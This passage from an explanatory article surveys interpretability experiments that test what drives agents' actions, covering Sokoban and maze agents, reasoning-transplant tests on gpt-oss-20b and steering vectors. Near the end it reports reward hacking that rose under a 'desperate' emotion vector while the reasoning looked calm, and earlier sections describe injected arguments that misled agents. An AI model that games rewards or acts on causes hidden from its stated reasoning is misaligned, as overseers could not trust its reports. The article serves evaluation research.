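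They then erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step, but still let those channels respond to the current image. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Part of that gap could have come from erasing more channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

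Next, the researchers tried to force a different move at 10,000 moments of play. Writing into the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than using a probe's vector for box movements (82.5 per cent). For the agent's own movements, writing into the channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and using the probe's vector only 20.7 per cent. The channels for the agent's movements affect its choice of move only when it is not pushing a box, but the test included moments when it was.

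According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes scored lower because a probe learns to give weight to any channel that helps predict the next move, including channels that play no part in causing that move. So when an intervention with a probe's vector fails, the agent may still use the information, and the vector may be a poor direction for changing it.

Because the routes could be read channel by channel, the team could also study the weights that build them. Some weights extend a route by one square in the same direction, and others turn a corner. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In one level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

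This mechanism supplies some of the missing evidence for evaluation, because it shows how the network can reject a route that runs into an obstacle. It also led to the prediction that multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 would keep longer routes stable, and with that change the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

The mechanism also explains why the agent usually prefers short routes. The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step during training, but its path channels do not record a route's length. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An evaluator who had watched only ordinary play might have concluded that the agent compared lengths.

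### What a maze agent pursues

An agent's internal activity can also help show which goal it is pursuing. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right-hand corner, where the cheese had usually been during training.

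The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes, so neither "seeks cheese" nor "seeks the corner" describes it fully. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The agent's choice therefore depended partly on the layout, including how close the cheese was.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. By looking at them, the team found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They then changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one of these 11 channels, to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. It responded less reliably when that place was far from its usual path to the corner.

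As a control, the team replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the most likely move changed in 11 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from the location of the cheese, but the channels also carried some other information.

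The team also recorded how the agent's activity differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner. Adding it drew the agent more strongly to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. An evaluator who tried only adding or only subtracting could have missed one of these effects.

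These results rule out the simple explanation that the agent fails because it cannot detect cheese outside the corner. It tracks the cheese's location and can act on it, but in some mazes it still goes to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

### Does written reasoning drive a language-model agent?

Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to explain their actions in plain words. An evaluator can change this text to test whether the reasoning affects the action.

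*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. In 396 tests, the researchers showed it one situation, added the beginning of the reasoning it had written in another, and forced it to choose a move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made in the situation shown.

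The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added a single sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, which could be enough to make it switch. In 201 cases, the suggested move differed from the one the model would otherwise have made. In those cases, the model always switched if the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 70 per cent, and it switched 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time.

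The text can therefore drive the action, but not all of the model's reasoning necessarily contributes to its choice. Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose at many points in its reasoning and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text also stated a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement. The second half of the reasoning may mostly elaborate on a decision already made.

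Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could read how firmly the model had settled on a move. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Replacing all the activity at the chosen layer for the last 12 tokens with activity from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues rightly say that the failed edits do not prove the model ignores the information. The probe also measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model would choose.

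Agents can differ in how easily wrong reasoning misleads them. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested a model and a retrained version of it on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. When researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it 81.75 per cent of the time and the retrained version 28.25 per cent. The retrained model may have recognised the bad argument or relied less on written arguments of any kind.

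Removing the reasoning helps distinguish these explanations. The retrained model chose correctly in 86.5 per cent of pairs when it wrote its own reasoning and in 80.75 per cent when it chose directly, so it could make most of the correct choices without the reasoning.

### Internal features that change what an agent does

Gong, Han and colleagues had more success with an internal change in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026). They studied how Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, decides whether to use a tool or reply in text. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". The first verb led to a tool call and the second did not. They averaged the difference in the model's activity over 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector".

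The researchers then used this vector on customer-service-style telecoms tasks from τ²-Bench, a test in which the agent has a long history of messages and 16 to 43 tools. They altered 200 decisions in each direction:

| Change | Tool-call vector | Random vector of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector where the model would call a tool | Stopped 36.7% of calls | 1.5% |
| Add the vector where the model would reply in text | Caused a call in 70.0% of cases | 0.0% |

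A vector found with coding requests therefore influences decisions in a very different task. But the model still made 63 per cent of the calls after the vector was removed, so the vector does not fully control the decision. The experiment also tests only whether the model calls a tool, not whether it chooses the right tool or has a good reason for calling it. Gong and colleagues found the same mechanism in seven models from three families.

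Other features have weaker effects. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) changed what language models internally represented about an opponent's strategy in repeated games. In about 70 per cent of trials, the models' play moved towards how they would have played against an opponent using the newly represented strategy. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the representation affected their play, but unreliably.

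An internal feature can also affect behaviour without appearing in the written reasoning. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it processed stories. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model compared possible activities raised an activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77 per cent of comparisons. Across 35 vectors, those that best predicted the model's original preferences also changed them most (a correlation of 0.85).

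These ratings measure stated preferences, but the team also reports effects on actions, including reward hacking, where a model earns reward by cheating. The Decoder reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and that in some cases the model's reasoning still looked calm and methodical. In those cases, an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results do not imply the model feels anything.

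### Why an intervention can mislead

Researchers can test only the concepts they think of, and the agent may use a different concept that resembles theirs. Bush and colleagues suspect this happened in Mini PacMan. They say that their procedure is general, but that the concepts have to suit the game. For an agent that plays Breakout, they suggest looking for an internal prediction of which bricks it will remove in the next ten hits, then changing that prediction to make it drill elsewhere. This would directly test the popular claim that such agents aim to make tunnels. Researchers can also examine the whole network before naming any concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues did this, but they could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels.

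Backup mechanisms can hide the effect of changing an internal state. If the corridor robot stores the charger's side in two places, changing one may make no difference even though the robot uses both. The maze agent had similar redundancy. Changing all 11 cheese channels redirected it slightly better than changing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so Mini and colleagues concluded that they had not found every mechanism that responds to cheese. Evaluators can use the effect of moving the real object as an upper benchmark. If an internal change has much less effect, they have probably missed a mechanism.

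A change can also push the network into a state that would never occur in normal use. Bush and colleagues found that weak changes did little and that very strong ones made their interventions less successful, probably because they produced such states. Comparing the results with those of random changes of equal size is a partial safeguard, because it shows how much a general disturbance can do. Another partial safeguard is to use activity recorded in a real situation, but even real activity may not fit where it is inserted. This mismatch could help explain why the maze agent sometimes changed its move even when the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

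The hardest problem with large models is the amount of work involved. People could inspect 96 Sokoban channels by hand, but gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 numbers per token in each layer. Automation may help. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail, then used a simple automatic method to find the same kinds of channel in four others. Researchers can also narrow the question, as Gong and colleagues did by studying a single decision and leaving the rest of the model unexplained. All these methods require access to the network's activity, but an outside evaluator who can only send text to an agent can still change its instructions or stored notes and watch what it does.
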